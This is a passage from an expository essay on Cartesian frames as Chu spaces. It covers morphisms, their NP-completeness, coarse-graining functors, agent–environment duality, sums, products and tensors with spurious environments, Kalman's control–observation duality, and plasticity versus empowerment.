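| | rain if and only if umbrella | sun if and only if umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | ns | nr |

The rows contain the same worlds as C1's rows, so the ensurable sets are the same, but there is no morphism in either direction. A morphism from C1 would have to send u to u and n to n, which would require C1 to have a column with ur above ns. C1's only columns are ur above nr and us above ns. The reverse direction fails for the same reason.

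If the agent had chosen differently, the weather would have been the same in C1 but different in the new frame. A list of ensurable sets cannot record this because it treats each row separately. A morphism compares whole columns, so it captures what would have happened under the agent's other options. For a theory of agency, this is a substantial addition to the definition of "ensurable".

In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (2000), the logician Johan van Benthem worked out exactly what morphisms preserve. He studied Chu spaces with two possible values in each cell, and statements built from facts about single cells using "and", "or", "for some row" and "for every column". He proved that a morphism exists from one finite space to another exactly when every such statement true of the first is also true of the second. His argument carries over to frames with any finite number of worlds.

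"S is ensurable" has the required form: there is a row such that, for every column, the cell is in S. The statement that distinguishes C1 from the frame with responsive weather also has this form: there are two rows such that every column has either ur in the first and nr in the second, or us in the first and ns in the second.

Observability does not have this form, because its definition begins "for any two agent options", and van Benthem's statements may not begin with "for every row". An agent can lose observations along a morphism. For example, if the agent in C1 has committed to carrying the umbrella, only the row (ur, us) is left, and this agent observes rain trivially, as every agent with one option does. A morphism runs from its frame to C1, where rain is not observable, so stronger agents do not always observe more, even though they ensure more. Van Benthem adds that statements with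 "for every row" do carry over if the forward function reaches every row of the target. In that case the stronger agent can still observe everything the weaker one could, because it has no new options that would require new conditional policies.

### Two ways to be stronger

Suppose that two people shake hands only if both reach out. Let w₁ be the world with a handshake and w₀ the world without one. One person's frame is:

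| | other holds back | other reaches out |
|---|---|---|
| hold back | w₀ | w₀ |
| reach out | w₀ | w₁ |

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares this matrix with the frame that has one row, one column and the single entry w₀. Morphisms run in both directions:

- From the handshake frame to the one-entry frame, g sends both rows to the only row, and h sends the only column to "other holds back". The equation holds because that column contains only w₀.
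- From the one-entry frame to the handshake frame, g sends the only row to "hold back", and h sends both columns to the only column. The equation holds because the row "hold back" contains only w₀.

Each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, and both can ensure exactly the sets that contain w₀. But the frames are not equivalent, since a handshake is possible in only one of them. When two frames are biextensionally equivalent, we can choose morphisms in both directions so that composing them sends every option to one with the same row of worlds. Here, any composition that passes through the one-entry frame sends "hold back" and "reach out" to the same option, although their rows differ.

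Garrabrant explains that his reading of morphisms had combined two notions of strength. The agent in the one-entry frame is stronger because its environment can interfere less, as if the other person had promised to hold back. The agent in the handshake frame is stronger because it has more options. A single morphism can involve both kinds of change, so we can't infer from its existence which kind of strength the second agent has more of. We have to look at g and h.

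Finding a morphism can also be hard. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether one exists, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. If so, a proposed morphism can be checked quickly, but a fast way to find one would also give fast solutions to a very large class of other difficult problems. There are only 64 pairs of functions to try from C1 to C2 (16 choices for g and 4 for h), but 10²⁰ between two ten-by-ten frames.

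The conjecture is true, and a short construction proves it. Start with 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It gives a list of conditions, each of which concerns three true-or-false variables, and asks whether some assignment of values meets all of them. Build two frames from the list:

1. C has a row for each variable and a column for each way of meeting a single condition. Each cell records the variable, the condition, and the value that this way of meeting the condition gives the variable. If the condition doesn't mention the variable, the cell has a blank in place of the value.
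2. D has a row for each variable paired with a value, and a column for each condition. Each cell records the variable, the condition and the value, again with a blank if the condition doesn't mention the variable.

Each cell specifies its variable and condition, so a morphism from C to D must send each variable to one of its own two values and each condition to one of the ways of meeting it. The equation requires these choices to agree wherever a condition contains a variable. A morphism therefore exists exactly when a single assignment meets every condition, so a fast test for morphisms would also be a fast test for 3-SAT. For large frames, "at least as strong as" is clearly defined but has no practical general test. The list of ensurable sets can rule out a morphism but can't confirm that one exists.

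### Maps between levels of description

Morphisms in Chu(W) compare frames over the same worlds. To compare a detailed description with a coarser one, we need a function p from the detailed worlds W to the coarse worlds V. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post, turns p into a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V). The functor replaces the world w in each cell with p(w) and keeps the rows, the columns, and both functions of every morphism. These functions still form a morphism because applying p to both sides of the equation that defines a morphism leaves them equal.

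Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give an example about snacks. The agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment settles which fruit is available and whether there is any chocolate:

| | orange | apple | orange and chocolate | apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Let p record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The rows become (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2), and merging duplicate columns leaves a two-by-two matrix. This matrix no longer distinguishes the kinds of fruit because the agent enjoys them equally.

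Coarsening can also make an event observable without the agent learning anything about it. Rain is not observable in C1. If we forget the umbrella, ur and nr both become "rain" and us and ns both become "sun", so both rows become (rain, sun). Because the two options now have identical rows, either one counts as "the first if it rains, otherwise the second", which makes rain observable in the coarse frame.

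This example is rather cheap. Once we forget the umbrella, the agent is a bystander, and a bystander observes everything. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* has a better one, in which an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer takes energy and makes the AI hot. It can also answer without thinking, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer. The worlds record whether the number is prime, whether the answer is accurate and whether the AI is hot:

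| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | accurate, hot | accurate, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | inaccurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| say "prime" without thinking | accurate, cool | inaccurate, cool |
| say "not prime" without thinking | inaccurate, cool | accurate, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | accurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | inaccurate, hot | accurate, hot |

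If we ignore heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows cover every combination of an accurate or inaccurate answer in each column, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime. It also controls whether its answer is accurate.

When we include heat, the AI can no longer observe whether the number is prime. Observability would require a row for the policy "say 'prime' without thinking if the number is prime, otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking". That row would have to be accurate and cool in both columns, which is impossible because the AI can't always be right without doing the computation. Each column also contains four different worlds, so observability would require 16 rows, one for each way of pairing a world from one column with a world from the other, and the matrix has only six.

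A conditional policy has to match the fixed options exactly, but an agent that checks a fact before acting usually differs internally from one that acts without checking. The agent therefore counts as observing the fact only if the description leaves out that difference. A description that included every physical detail would probably include some trace of nearly every check, so hardly anything that an agent has to check would be observable. Whether a fact is observable in this theory thus depends on both the agent and the level of description, and the theory does not determine which level to use.

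The effect runs in only one direction. A property that is observable in the detailed description stays observable in the coarse one if the coarse one can still express it, because rows that match world for world still match after we apply p. The ultimatum game is not a counterexample, because the payoffs alone cannot always express which offer the proposer made.

We can see that observation depends on description without using a functor, by rewriting the cells of a table and applying the definition again. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists this rewriting as an operation on single frames, separately from the functor. The functor adds the guarantee that if D is at least as strong as C in the detailed description, it still is in the coarse one. The proof is again a single line, in which we apply p to the equation. New comparisons can also appear in the coarse description. Seeing the sky affected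 only what the agent did with its umbrella, so once we forget the umbrella, every row of C1 and C2 is (rain, sun). There is now a morphism from C2 to C1, and the two frames are equivalent.

Going from a coarse description to a detailed one requires a more complicated construction, because a coarse world may correspond to many detailed ones. Garrabrant lets the environment fill in the missing details. Each column of the new frame combines a column of the old one with a function that picks a detailed world for each coarse one. If we start with the bystander's row (rain, sun) and put the umbrella back, there are four such functions, since "rain" can become ur or nr and "sun" can become us or ns. This gives eight columns, which merge into four, one for each umbrella world. If we then forget the umbrella again, we get a frame equivalent to the bystander's. But going from C1 to the coarse frame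 and back does not restore C1, because the environment now chooses whether the agent carries an umbrella, a choice the agent made in C1. Garrabrant later uses a general form of this construction to define subagents.

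## Are agent and environment really interchangeable?

Agent and environment play almost the same role in a morphism between frames, since its two functions differ only in direction. If we swap agent and environment in both frames, the same two functions still satisfy the same equation, but the morphism runs the other way. This symmetry lets Garrabrant prove facts about agents and environments in pairs, though it is less clear that both facts in a pair are always meaningful.

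### Transposing a frame

The **dual** of a frame C = (A, E, ·), written C*, has E as its agent and A as its environment, and it assigns the same world to each pair of options. Its matrix is the transpose of C's, with the rows turned into columns. Transposing twice restores the original frame. The dual of C1 has the weather in the agent's place:

| C1* | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| r | ur | nr |
| s | us | ns |

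In Alice's frame for the lamp, the environment was Bob, so the dual of Alice's frame is Bob's.

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, where D = (B, F, ⋆). In the dual frames D* and C*, the agents are F and E, so h, which maps F to E, becomes the forward function and g the backward one. The pair (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C* because it must satisfy the original equation, a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, with its sides swapped. For example, the morphism from C1 to C2 becomes a morphism from C2* to C1*, so the weather is at least as strong when paired with the agent that doesn't see the sky as when paired with the one that does.

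In his slides, Garrabrant states the symmetry as a theorem that Chu(W) is isomorphic to its opposite category, through the functor that sends C to C* and (g, h) to (h, g). Many categories lack this property, including Set. The empty set has exactly one function to every set and none from any other set. If Set were isomorphic to its opposite, some set would have exactly one function from every set and none to any other set. Only one-element sets have exactly one function from every set, and they also have functions to other sets.

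Because Chu(W) is self-dual, reversing the morphisms and swapping agent and environment in any theorem about its morphisms gives another theorem that needs no separate proof. But a frame need not be equivalent to its own dual. The agent controls the umbrella in C1 and the rain in C1*, and there is no morphism between these two frames in either direction.

### Sum and product

The sum and the product show how the symmetry is useful. In the **product** C & D, the environment chooses which of the two games is played. An environment option is a single option from either environment, and an agent option is a pair (a, b), with one option from each agent. If the environment option comes from C's environment, it determines the world together with a, and if it comes from D's, it determines the world together with b. The **sum** C ⊕ D exchanges these roles, so the agent chooses the game. An agent option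 is a single option from either agent, and an environment option is a pair, with one response for each case.

The rain-only and sun-only umbrella frames have one column each and the rows u and n, so their product has four rows, one for each pair of choices:

| rain-only & sun-only | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| (u, u) | ur | us |
| (n, n) | nr | ns |
| (u, n) | ur | ns |
| (n, u) | nr | us |

This is C2 with its rows renamed. The pair (u, n) means "umbrella in the rain frame, none in the sun frame", which is the policy u↔r. An agent that has to prepare an option for each frame has the same options as one that sees the weather and then chooses.

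We can get the sum of the same two frames without using its definition, through the formula C ⊕ D = (C* & D*)*:

1. Transpose both frames. The rain-only frame becomes a single row, (ur, nr), and the sun-only frame becomes a single row, (us, ns).
2. Take the product. There is only one pair of rows, and the columns of both frames stand side by side, which gives the single row (ur, nr, us, ns).
3. Transpose the result. This gives a single column with four rows, one for each world.

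The agent of the sum chooses the weather as well as the umbrella but cannot observe whether it rains. The agent of the product can observe whether it rains but cannot control it.

The two operations also mirror each other in the order of strength. The sum is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both of the originals, and the product is the strongest agent that is no stronger than either. Garrabrant proves the first fact by constructing a morphism from each frame into the sum and showing that any pair of morphisms from the two frames to a third combines into exactly one morphism from the sum. For the product, he only has to transpose the frames, apply the first result and transpose back. This saves a little work, but not much, since a direct proof for products is no harder than the one for sums. The saving grows with the number of operations, because each one, including the tensor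 that joins two agents into a team, has a counterpart under transposition.

### What the environment can prevent

Duality also lets us find what an environment can ensure or prevent by asking what the agent of the dual frame can. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* notes a trade-off, whose proof it calls trivial, that if the agent can ensure S, the environment cannot prevent it. If the agent can ensure S, some row a lies entirely inside S. If the environment could also prevent S, some column e would lie entirely outside S. The row and column cross at the cell a · e, which would then have to be both inside and outside S, and that is impossible.

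Morphisms give another proof, though it takes longer than looking at one cell. Let T be the set of worlds outside S. If the agent can ensure S, there is a morphism from 1_S to C. If the environment could also prevent S, there would be a morphism from 1_T to C*, and so, by duality, one from C to the dual of 1_T. Composing the two would give a morphism from 1_S to the dual of 1_T, which would require a world in both S and T, but S and T are disjoint.

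The converse of the trade-off fails. In C1, the agent can't ensure the set {ur, ns}, where its umbrella matches the weather, but the weather can't prevent a match either, because each column contains one of these two worlds.

The trade-off gives another proof that an agent cannot both observe and control the same set. If the agent observes S, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. If a column lies inside, the environment can ensure S, so the agent can't prevent it. If a column lies outside, the environment can prevent S, so the agent can't ensure it. When there are columns of both kinds, the environment controls S. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for his Alignment Newsletter, based his explanation of observability on the point that an observable property has to be completely under the environment's control. Such control is necessary but not sufficient for observability,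 since in C1 the weather controls whether it rains and the agent still can't observe it.

### Two meanings of "could"

All of this holds whatever the rows and columns stand for. The rows are always the agent's choices, but Garrabrant allows two readings of the columns. They may also be choices, as when Alice's environment is Bob, or they may represent the agent's uncertainty, which is a better reading when the environment is the weather.

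On the second reading, Garrabrant warned, taking the dual "may be doing something weird". It swaps the "could" in "I could carry an umbrella" with the "could" in "it could rain". If we add probabilities, it also swaps a probabilistic forecast with a mixed strategy, in which the agent picks an option at random. The two look the same in a matrix, but an agent can choose any odds for its mixed strategy, while the odds in a forecast have to be based on evidence.

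Some of the dual notions still make good sense when a column is read as a hypothesis about how the world responds to each of the agent's options. "The environment can prevent S" then means that the agent hasn't ruled out a hypothesis on which S is out of reach. The trade-off means that if the agent has an option that guarantees S, no hypothesis it still considers possible puts S out of reach.

Another success is the sub-environment, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define by applying their definition of a subagent to the transposed frames. They prove that the two notions coincide for members of a team. For example, saying that Alice is part of the team of Alice and Bob is equivalent to saying that the team's environment is part of Alice's environment, which also includes Bob.

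Other pairs separate once we ask what they mean. The same paper calls deleting rows "committing" and deleting columns "assuming", and each operation is the other one carried out on the dual. In its example, a driver chooses between two roads, and the numbers record how much she likes each outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The matrix records both a commitment and an assumption as a deletion, but she controls only whether the commitment holds. If she commits to the highway, she deletes the first row, and she can keep that commitment in any weather. If she assumes that it won't rain, she deletes the first column, and the seaside road then looks at least as good as the highway in every remaining case. But it may rain anyway, and if she has taken the seaside road, she gets 1 instead of 5.

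Observation is harder still to carry over. The mirror image of C2 is the sum of a frame in which the agent carries an umbrella and a frame in which it doesn't, where the weather can be r or s in each:

| | rain either way | sun either way | rain if and only if umbrella | sun if and only if umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns | ns | nr |

If we apply the definition of "observable" to the dual, the environment observes the umbrella. That description is fair if the environment is a person with a hose who can see whether the agent has an umbrella. But if the columns represent uncertainty, nothing in the environment needs to see the umbrella. The frame then describes an agent that hasn't ruled out that the weather depends on its umbrella. The extra rows in C2 were the point of the example, but here we would probably want to delete the extra columns. Garrabrant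 calls these unwanted columns spurious environments, and later in the series he defines a variant of the sum that can leave some of them out.

Shah raised the general worry that the environment's versions of agent notions "may not have nice philosophical interpretations". He illustrated the formalism with a deliberately unnatural agent, the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, and it can prevent a hot world. The definitions apply to the atmosphere even though nobody thinks it makes choices.

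One could use this to object to the symmetry itself, arguing that choosing is what distinguishes an agent. On this view, since only one side chooses in most frames, a theory in which the two sides are interchangeable has left out what it was meant to describe. Shah's account suggests the reply that *if* we treat part of the world as capable of choice, a frame describes the options it has. The frame doesn't determine whether we should treat it that way.

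The reply is sound, but it implies that nothing in Chu(W) can identify the agents in a world, because any test that treats rows and columns alike will pass both the atmosphere and the ice sheets. The difference between agent and environment has to come from something added later, such as preferences. Garrabrant noticed this when he compared frames with games, where both players have utilities, and remarked that it is a bit weird to give the environment a utility function.

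### Kalman's duality

Engineers found a duality between acting and observing long before Cartesian frames, and without category theory. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus the effect of an input. He called a system completely controllable if every starting state has a sequence of inputs that brings it to zero in finite time. Observability concerns the reverse problem of reconstructing the state from measurements.

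Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v. At each step p becomes p + v, and v becomes v + u, where u is a push. The cart is controllable, since the pushes −(p + 2v) and then p + v bring it to rest at zero. It is also observable if we can measure only its position, because two successive positions give the velocity, but not if we can measure only its velocity, because the starting position remains unknown.

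To form the dual system, we transpose the matrix and put an input where the sensor was. The new system has two coordinates, x and z. Without a push, x stays the same at each step and z becomes x + z. The position sensor becomes a push on x, which can steer both coordinates because x feeds into z. The velocity sensor becomes a push on z, which never affects x. So the cart is observable with a given sensor exactly when the dual system is controllable with the corresponding push. Gilbert (1963) remarked on the "striking similarity" of the two definitions, in which the rows of one matrix take the place of the columns of another.

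Kalman used the duality to solve the practical problem of filtering, or estimating a signal from noisy measurements. He showed that filtering is the dual of optimal regulation, so a method for one also works for the other. This duality has been more useful than the one between agent and environment in Cartesian frames, and it requires only linear algebra.

In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman wrote that nobody yet knew whether the duality principle held as a theorem outside the linear case. He thought the difficulties lay in formulating it and seemed to point towards category theory, since duality in both control theory and category theory is about "reversing arrows". Later theorists used categorical methods to extend the duality to some nonlinear systems, including bilinear and polynomial ones.

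Kalman's duality differs from the one in Chu(W), although the two share vocabulary. Kalman's exchanges control and observation, while transposing a frame exchanges the agent's control with the environment's. The cart with a position sensor is both completely controllable and completely observable, but no set of worlds can be both controllable and observable in a frame whose environment has any options.

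### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel, also without category theory. It starts with a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. An agent is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment does the same for the next observation. Swapping the names of the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

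They measure influence with directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much one sequence reduces our uncertainty about the next item of another, beyond what the earlier items of that other sequence already reveal. They also generalise it to arbitrary stretches of time. The two definitions are:

- **Empowerment** is the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over a set of agents.
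- **Plasticity** is the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over a set of environments.

For a single agent in a single environment, there is nothing to maximise, and the main result follows almost immediately. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In poker, how much Alice's play influences Bob's is the same quantity as how much Bob's play responds to Alice's.

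Suppose it rains each day with probability one half, whatever anyone does, and an agent carries an umbrella exactly when it sees rain. Its plasticity is one bit a day, the most it could have, and its empowerment is zero. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment, measured over the same period, add up to at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the size of the smaller of the action and observation sets. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise chance decides. The mouse learns most from the light in room 0 and fully controls it in room n. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, derives a similar limit from the capacity of the interface. If everything that passes between agent and environment fits into b bits, the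 information flowing in the two directions totals at most b bits.

In Cartesian frames, this correspondence holds in only one direction, since the environment can control something that the agent fails to observe. The theories also give different results in simple cases. Under Garrabrant's definition of observation, an agent with a single option observes every set of worlds, while an agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. This is because a frame lists what an agent could do, while an agent's plasticity depends on what it actually does. The agent of C2, for example, observes rain even if it carries its umbrella every day.

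The puzzle about "could" also arises in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, which asks how an environment could have unfolded differently. It suggests an answer from Pearl's theory of causality, in which an outside experimenter intervenes on the environment. Intervention is a third way to read the columns of a frame, besides choice and uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, which could not have unfolded differently, every agent has zero plasticity, however attentive it is. So the difficulty arises in any theory that gives the environment alternatives in the same sense as the agent, whether or not the theory uses category theory.

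Abel and colleagues speculate that an input–output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Their mirror result implies that if an agent passes this test in a given environment, the environment passes it too. A test based only on influence therefore can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that Chu(W) can't.

The symmetry breaks when one side starts to optimise. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) works out how an agent would act to maximise its plasticity. In a small test environment with two states and two actions, the best policy for plasticity is deterministic, while the best policy for empowerment randomises in both states. This makes sense because actions reveal most about what the agent saw when they depend on nothing else, but they can carry information into the world only if they vary. In a larger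 environment, the agent could enter a room where it could move freely or one where every action sent it to a random square, and the agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room. Plasticity and empowerment have mirrored definitions, but they lead to quite different behaviour because an agent can change only its own half of the exchange.

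## What did the existing theory of Chu spaces supply, and what had to be added?

Duality is one of the things Garrabrant could take from the theory of Chu spaces without developing it himself. This suggests an argument from reuse. Once he had recognised frames as Chu spaces, he could take over a finished theory instead of building his own. He comes close to stating this argument in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, where he explains that that post and the next mostly discuss standard facts about Chu spaces and interpret them as statements about agency. The strength of the argument depends on what the existing theory contained and how well it fitted agents.

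### What came ready-made

Chu spaces are a special case of the Chu construction, a general method for building self-dual categories. The construction is closely related to linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. A proof in linear logic normally has to use each assumption exactly once, so "and" and "or" each split into an additive and a multiplicative version. Garrabrant took his symbols from linear logic.

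| Ready-made | Meaning for agents |
|---|---|
| Chu(W) | all frames over the same worlds, with the morphisms that compare them |
| biextensional equivalence | sameness of frames, apart from duplicate options |
| dual, C* | agent and environment swap places |
| sum, C ⊕ D | the agent chooses which of two games to play |
| product, C & D | the environment chooses which of two games to play |
| tensor, C ⊗ D | two agents act as a team |
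| par, C ⅋ D | two environments act as a team |
| internal hom, C ⊸ D | D's agent with a gap that C's agent could fill |

The internal hom C ⊸ D is an object that represents all the morphisms from C to D. Its agent has one option for each morphism, and each of its possible environments combines an option for C's agent with an environment for D. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in the series, illustrates this with a football team that has lost a player. The rest of the team faces the usual environment of a football team, plus whoever fills the gap.

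Par is much less useful. We get it by transposing two frames, taking their tensor and transposing back. If anything outside both agents controls some fact about the world, such as the state of the sky above two people, the agent of the par has no options. Garrabrant expected to use it rarely and included it for completeness.

The existing theory also contained theorems, such as the associativity of the tensor, which means that a team of three is the same whichever two join first. But Garrabrant proves such facts from the definitions, so reusing the theory saved him less work than one might expect. He also left the wider categorical theory aside, citing limited time and limited familiarity with category theory. A year later, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild still listed the connection with linear logic as potentially fruitful. The main benefit of the existing theory was a set of definitions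 that already worked together. The tensor is the best test of whether those definitions also suited agents.

### Two people and one lamp

Let C = (A, E, ·) be Alice's frame and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Bob's. The agent of C ⊗ D has an option for each pair (a, b), since the team decides what both of them do. Its environments are the morphisms from C to D*. Each consists of a function g from A to F and a function h from B to E, with

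a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

for every a and b. The function h turns each choice of Bob's into an environment for Alice, and g turns each choice of Alice's into an environment for Bob. Both must lead to the same world.

We can picture an environment of the tensor as a filled-in grid with a row for each of Alice's options and a column for each of Bob's. Once we fix Bob's choice, Alice must face a situation from her own frame, so each column of the grid must match a column of her frame. Likewise, each row of the grid must match a column of Bob's frame. Apart from duplicates, every grid that meets both conditions is an environment of the tensor.

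In the lamp example, let P be the world where somebody presses a button and N the world where nobody does. Alice's frame has the rows (P, P) for pressing and (P, N) for not pressing, and Bob's frame is the same. The columns of each frame are also (P, P) and (P, N), so every row and column of the grid must start with P. That settles three of the four cells:

| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
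| Alice presses | P | P |
| Alice does not press | P | ? |

The last cell can be N or P, because (P, N) and (P, P) are both allowed. Of the 16 possible pairs of functions, exactly two are morphisms, so the tensor has two environments:

| | first environment | second environment |
|---|---|---|
| both press | P | P |
| only Alice presses | P | P |
| only Bob presses | P | P |
| neither presses | N | P |

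The first environment is the one we wanted. In the second, the lamp lights even if neither Alice nor Bob presses a button, as if a third person had pressed one. But they are the only people in the story, and their intended team frame has a single column.

Alice and Bob together should be able to keep the lamp dark, but because of the extra column, no row of the tensor guarantees N. If we merge the three identical rows and swap the columns, we get Alice's own frame back, so in the tensor Alice and Bob together are exactly as powerful as Alice alone. Since the tensor respects equivalence, the same would be true of a team of a hundred.

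The grid can also be impossible to fill. Suppose Alice's frame gives her sole control of the lamp, with a single column containing lit and dark, and Bob's frame gives him the same. If Alice chooses lit and Bob chooses dark, no world fits both frames, so the tensor has four joint options and no environment. Garrabrant proves that this happens whenever two agents control the same set of worlds. The tensor therefore can't join a corporation to its own sales department if both control the same sales, even though he wanted to represent overlapping agents.

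### Environments that should not be there

The second environment is spurious, like the unwanted columns in the sum of umbrella frames. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses the same matrix for an example in which either of two players can destroy the Earth by pressing a button, and notes that the tensor would be right if there were three players. The extra environment is spurious only because of our interpretation, which is not an input to the tensor operation.

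His voting example shows that no other operation on the two frames could have done better. Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, the majority decides, and the worlds record only whether the party happens. Jack's frame then has three distinct columns: there is a party whatever he does, there is none whatever he does, or his vote decides. Kate's frame is the same. The tensor of the two contains every grid in which a vote for the party never prevents it, and there are six:

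- two in which the majority rules, one for each way Luke can vote
- two in which Jack's and Kate's votes don't matter
- one in which Jack decides alone
- one in which Kate decides alone

Only the first two are possible under majority rule. But all six are possible under another voting system, where a coin flip decides whether to use majority rule or make one of the three a dictator. Jack's and Kate's frames are the same under both systems, up to equivalence, so an operation that is given only these two frames can't produce the right team for both. The tensor includes every environment that the frames allow, which is a sensible default when we know nothing else about how the agents are related.

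Garrabrant solves this by letting the modeller delete columns. A **sub-tensor** keeps all the joint options of the tensor but can drop some of its environments. If we move Bob's choice back into the environment, the result must be equivalent to Alice's frame, and if we move Alice's choice back, it must be equivalent to Bob's. For the lamp, there are four possible selections of columns. If we keep only the second column, or none, N never occurs, so we can't recover Alice's frame. If we keep only the first, we get the intended team. Keeping both also satisfies the definition, so the lamp has two sub-tensors, and we have to choose between them.

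The sum needed the same treatment. Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the worlds are Alice's payoffs. She gets 2 if both players cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does, and 1 if neither does. Alice committed to cooperating has the single row (2, 0), and Alice committed to defecting has the row (3, 1). An agent that can choose which of the two to be should simply be Alice, but the sum has four columns:

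| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's move, so the last two columns, in which he responds to it, are spurious. A **sub-sum** keeps some of the columns, provided that each row on its own is still equivalent to the frame it came from. Of the 16 selections, the seven that contain all four payoffs qualify, including one that keeps only the two spurious columns. The condition therefore prevents us from deleting too much, but it doesn't determine which columns are real.

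More detailed worlds would solve the problem for the lamp. If the worlds record who pressed, each cell of the grid can contain only the world that matches its row and column, so the tensor has a single environment. Dropping that detail after taking the tensor gives the intended team, but dropping it before also gives the spurious environment. In categorical terms, the functor to the coarser worlds preserves sums and products but not tensors, which is awkward for a theory meant to work at many levels of description. More detail would not help with the prisoner's dilemma, because the sum lets the environment respond separately to each commitment, however detailed the worlds are.

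The operations borrowed from Chu spaces gave the agents the right options but could include too many environments. The corrected versions are less tidy, because two frames may have several sub-tensors or none. Garrabrant used the corrected versions in the next post to distinguish two kinds of subagent. Sub-sums describe an agent after it makes a commitment, and sub-tensors describe a member of a team.

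### What Garrabrant added for agency

Linear logic has no notion of seeing the weather or belonging to a team, so Garrabrant had to define such notions himself:

| Added | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ensurable, preventable and controllable sets | what the agent can bring about or rule out |
| observable sets | what the agent can make its choices depend on |
| subagent | an agent that is part of another, or what remains of one after a commitment |
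| sub-sum and sub-tensor | a sum or tensor without some of its spurious environments |
| committing and assuming | deleting options of the agent or of the environment |
| externalizing | moving a choice from the agent to the environment |
| internalizing | moving a choice from the environment to the agent |

He defined several of these using the borrowed operations, but most of the theory of agency is new. Only the second, third and seventh of the twelve posts in the series are mainly about standard material.

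Externalizing is a good example of what was added. It divides the agent's options into groups and lets the environment choose the group, while the agent decides in advance which option it would take from each. Internalizing does the reverse for the environment's options.

The umbrella frames show how this works. If we internalize the weather in C1, the agent chooses both the weather and the umbrella, which gives a frame with a single column and the rows ur, nr, us and ns. We can then externalize the weather again:

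1. Group the four options by weather, into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}.
2. Let the environment choose the group.
3. Let the agent pick one option from each group, which it can do in 2 × 2 = 4 ways.

The result is C2. Moving the weather into the agent and out again lets the agent respond to it. If we start from C2, the same round trip gives something equivalent to C2. Garrabrant later turned this into one of his definitions of observability.

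Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild explain externalizing with a team of two players. Player 1 chooses a group of team actions, and each of Player 2's options is a function that picks an action from whichever group Player 1 chose. This suits a player who moves second, but it may give too many options to one who moves at the same time. If the worlds record who pressed the button and we externalize Alice's choice, the remaining agent is Bob, who can respond to what she does. Like the tensor, externalizing assumes something about the relationship between the players, although here the agent has the extra options.

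### Earlier interpretations of Chu spaces

Other researchers had described Chu spaces in terms of players and minds long before 2020. Lafont and Streicher called them games in *Games semantics for linear logic* (1991), where each game consists of a set of strategies, a set of "co-strategies" and a function that evaluates each pair. A Cartesian frame has the same structure, but Lafont and Streicher used it to interpret linear logic and to generalise objects such as vector spaces and topological spaces.

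The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt gave the most elaborate earlier interpretation of Chu spaces in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995). He addressed a question that Descartes's critics had raised about how mind and body could interact if they were as different as Descartes claimed. Pratt models the body as a set of events and the mind as a set of states. Each cell of the matrix pairs an event with a state, and in the simplest case it holds 1 if the event has occurred in that state and 0 if it hasn't. An event leaves an impression on a state, and the mind can infer the event from the state. Transposing the matrix swaps mind and body.

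Pratt treats the interaction between mind and body as basic and derives the interactions within each from it. Suppose that the events are striking a match and the flame appearing:

| | before | struck | burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| strike | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flame | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every state that records the flame also records the strike, so the strike comes before the flame. Similarly, the mind can pass from one state to another only if the second records every event that the first does, so it can go from "struck" to "burning" but not back. Pratt gets an order in time from a matrix, without using a clock, as Garrabrant hoped to do 25 years later.

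This is less convincing as an answer to Descartes's critics, because the matrix records which events register in which states but doesn't explain how. Garrabrant came to criticize his own frames for a similar reason: they take the function from pairs of options to worlds as given.

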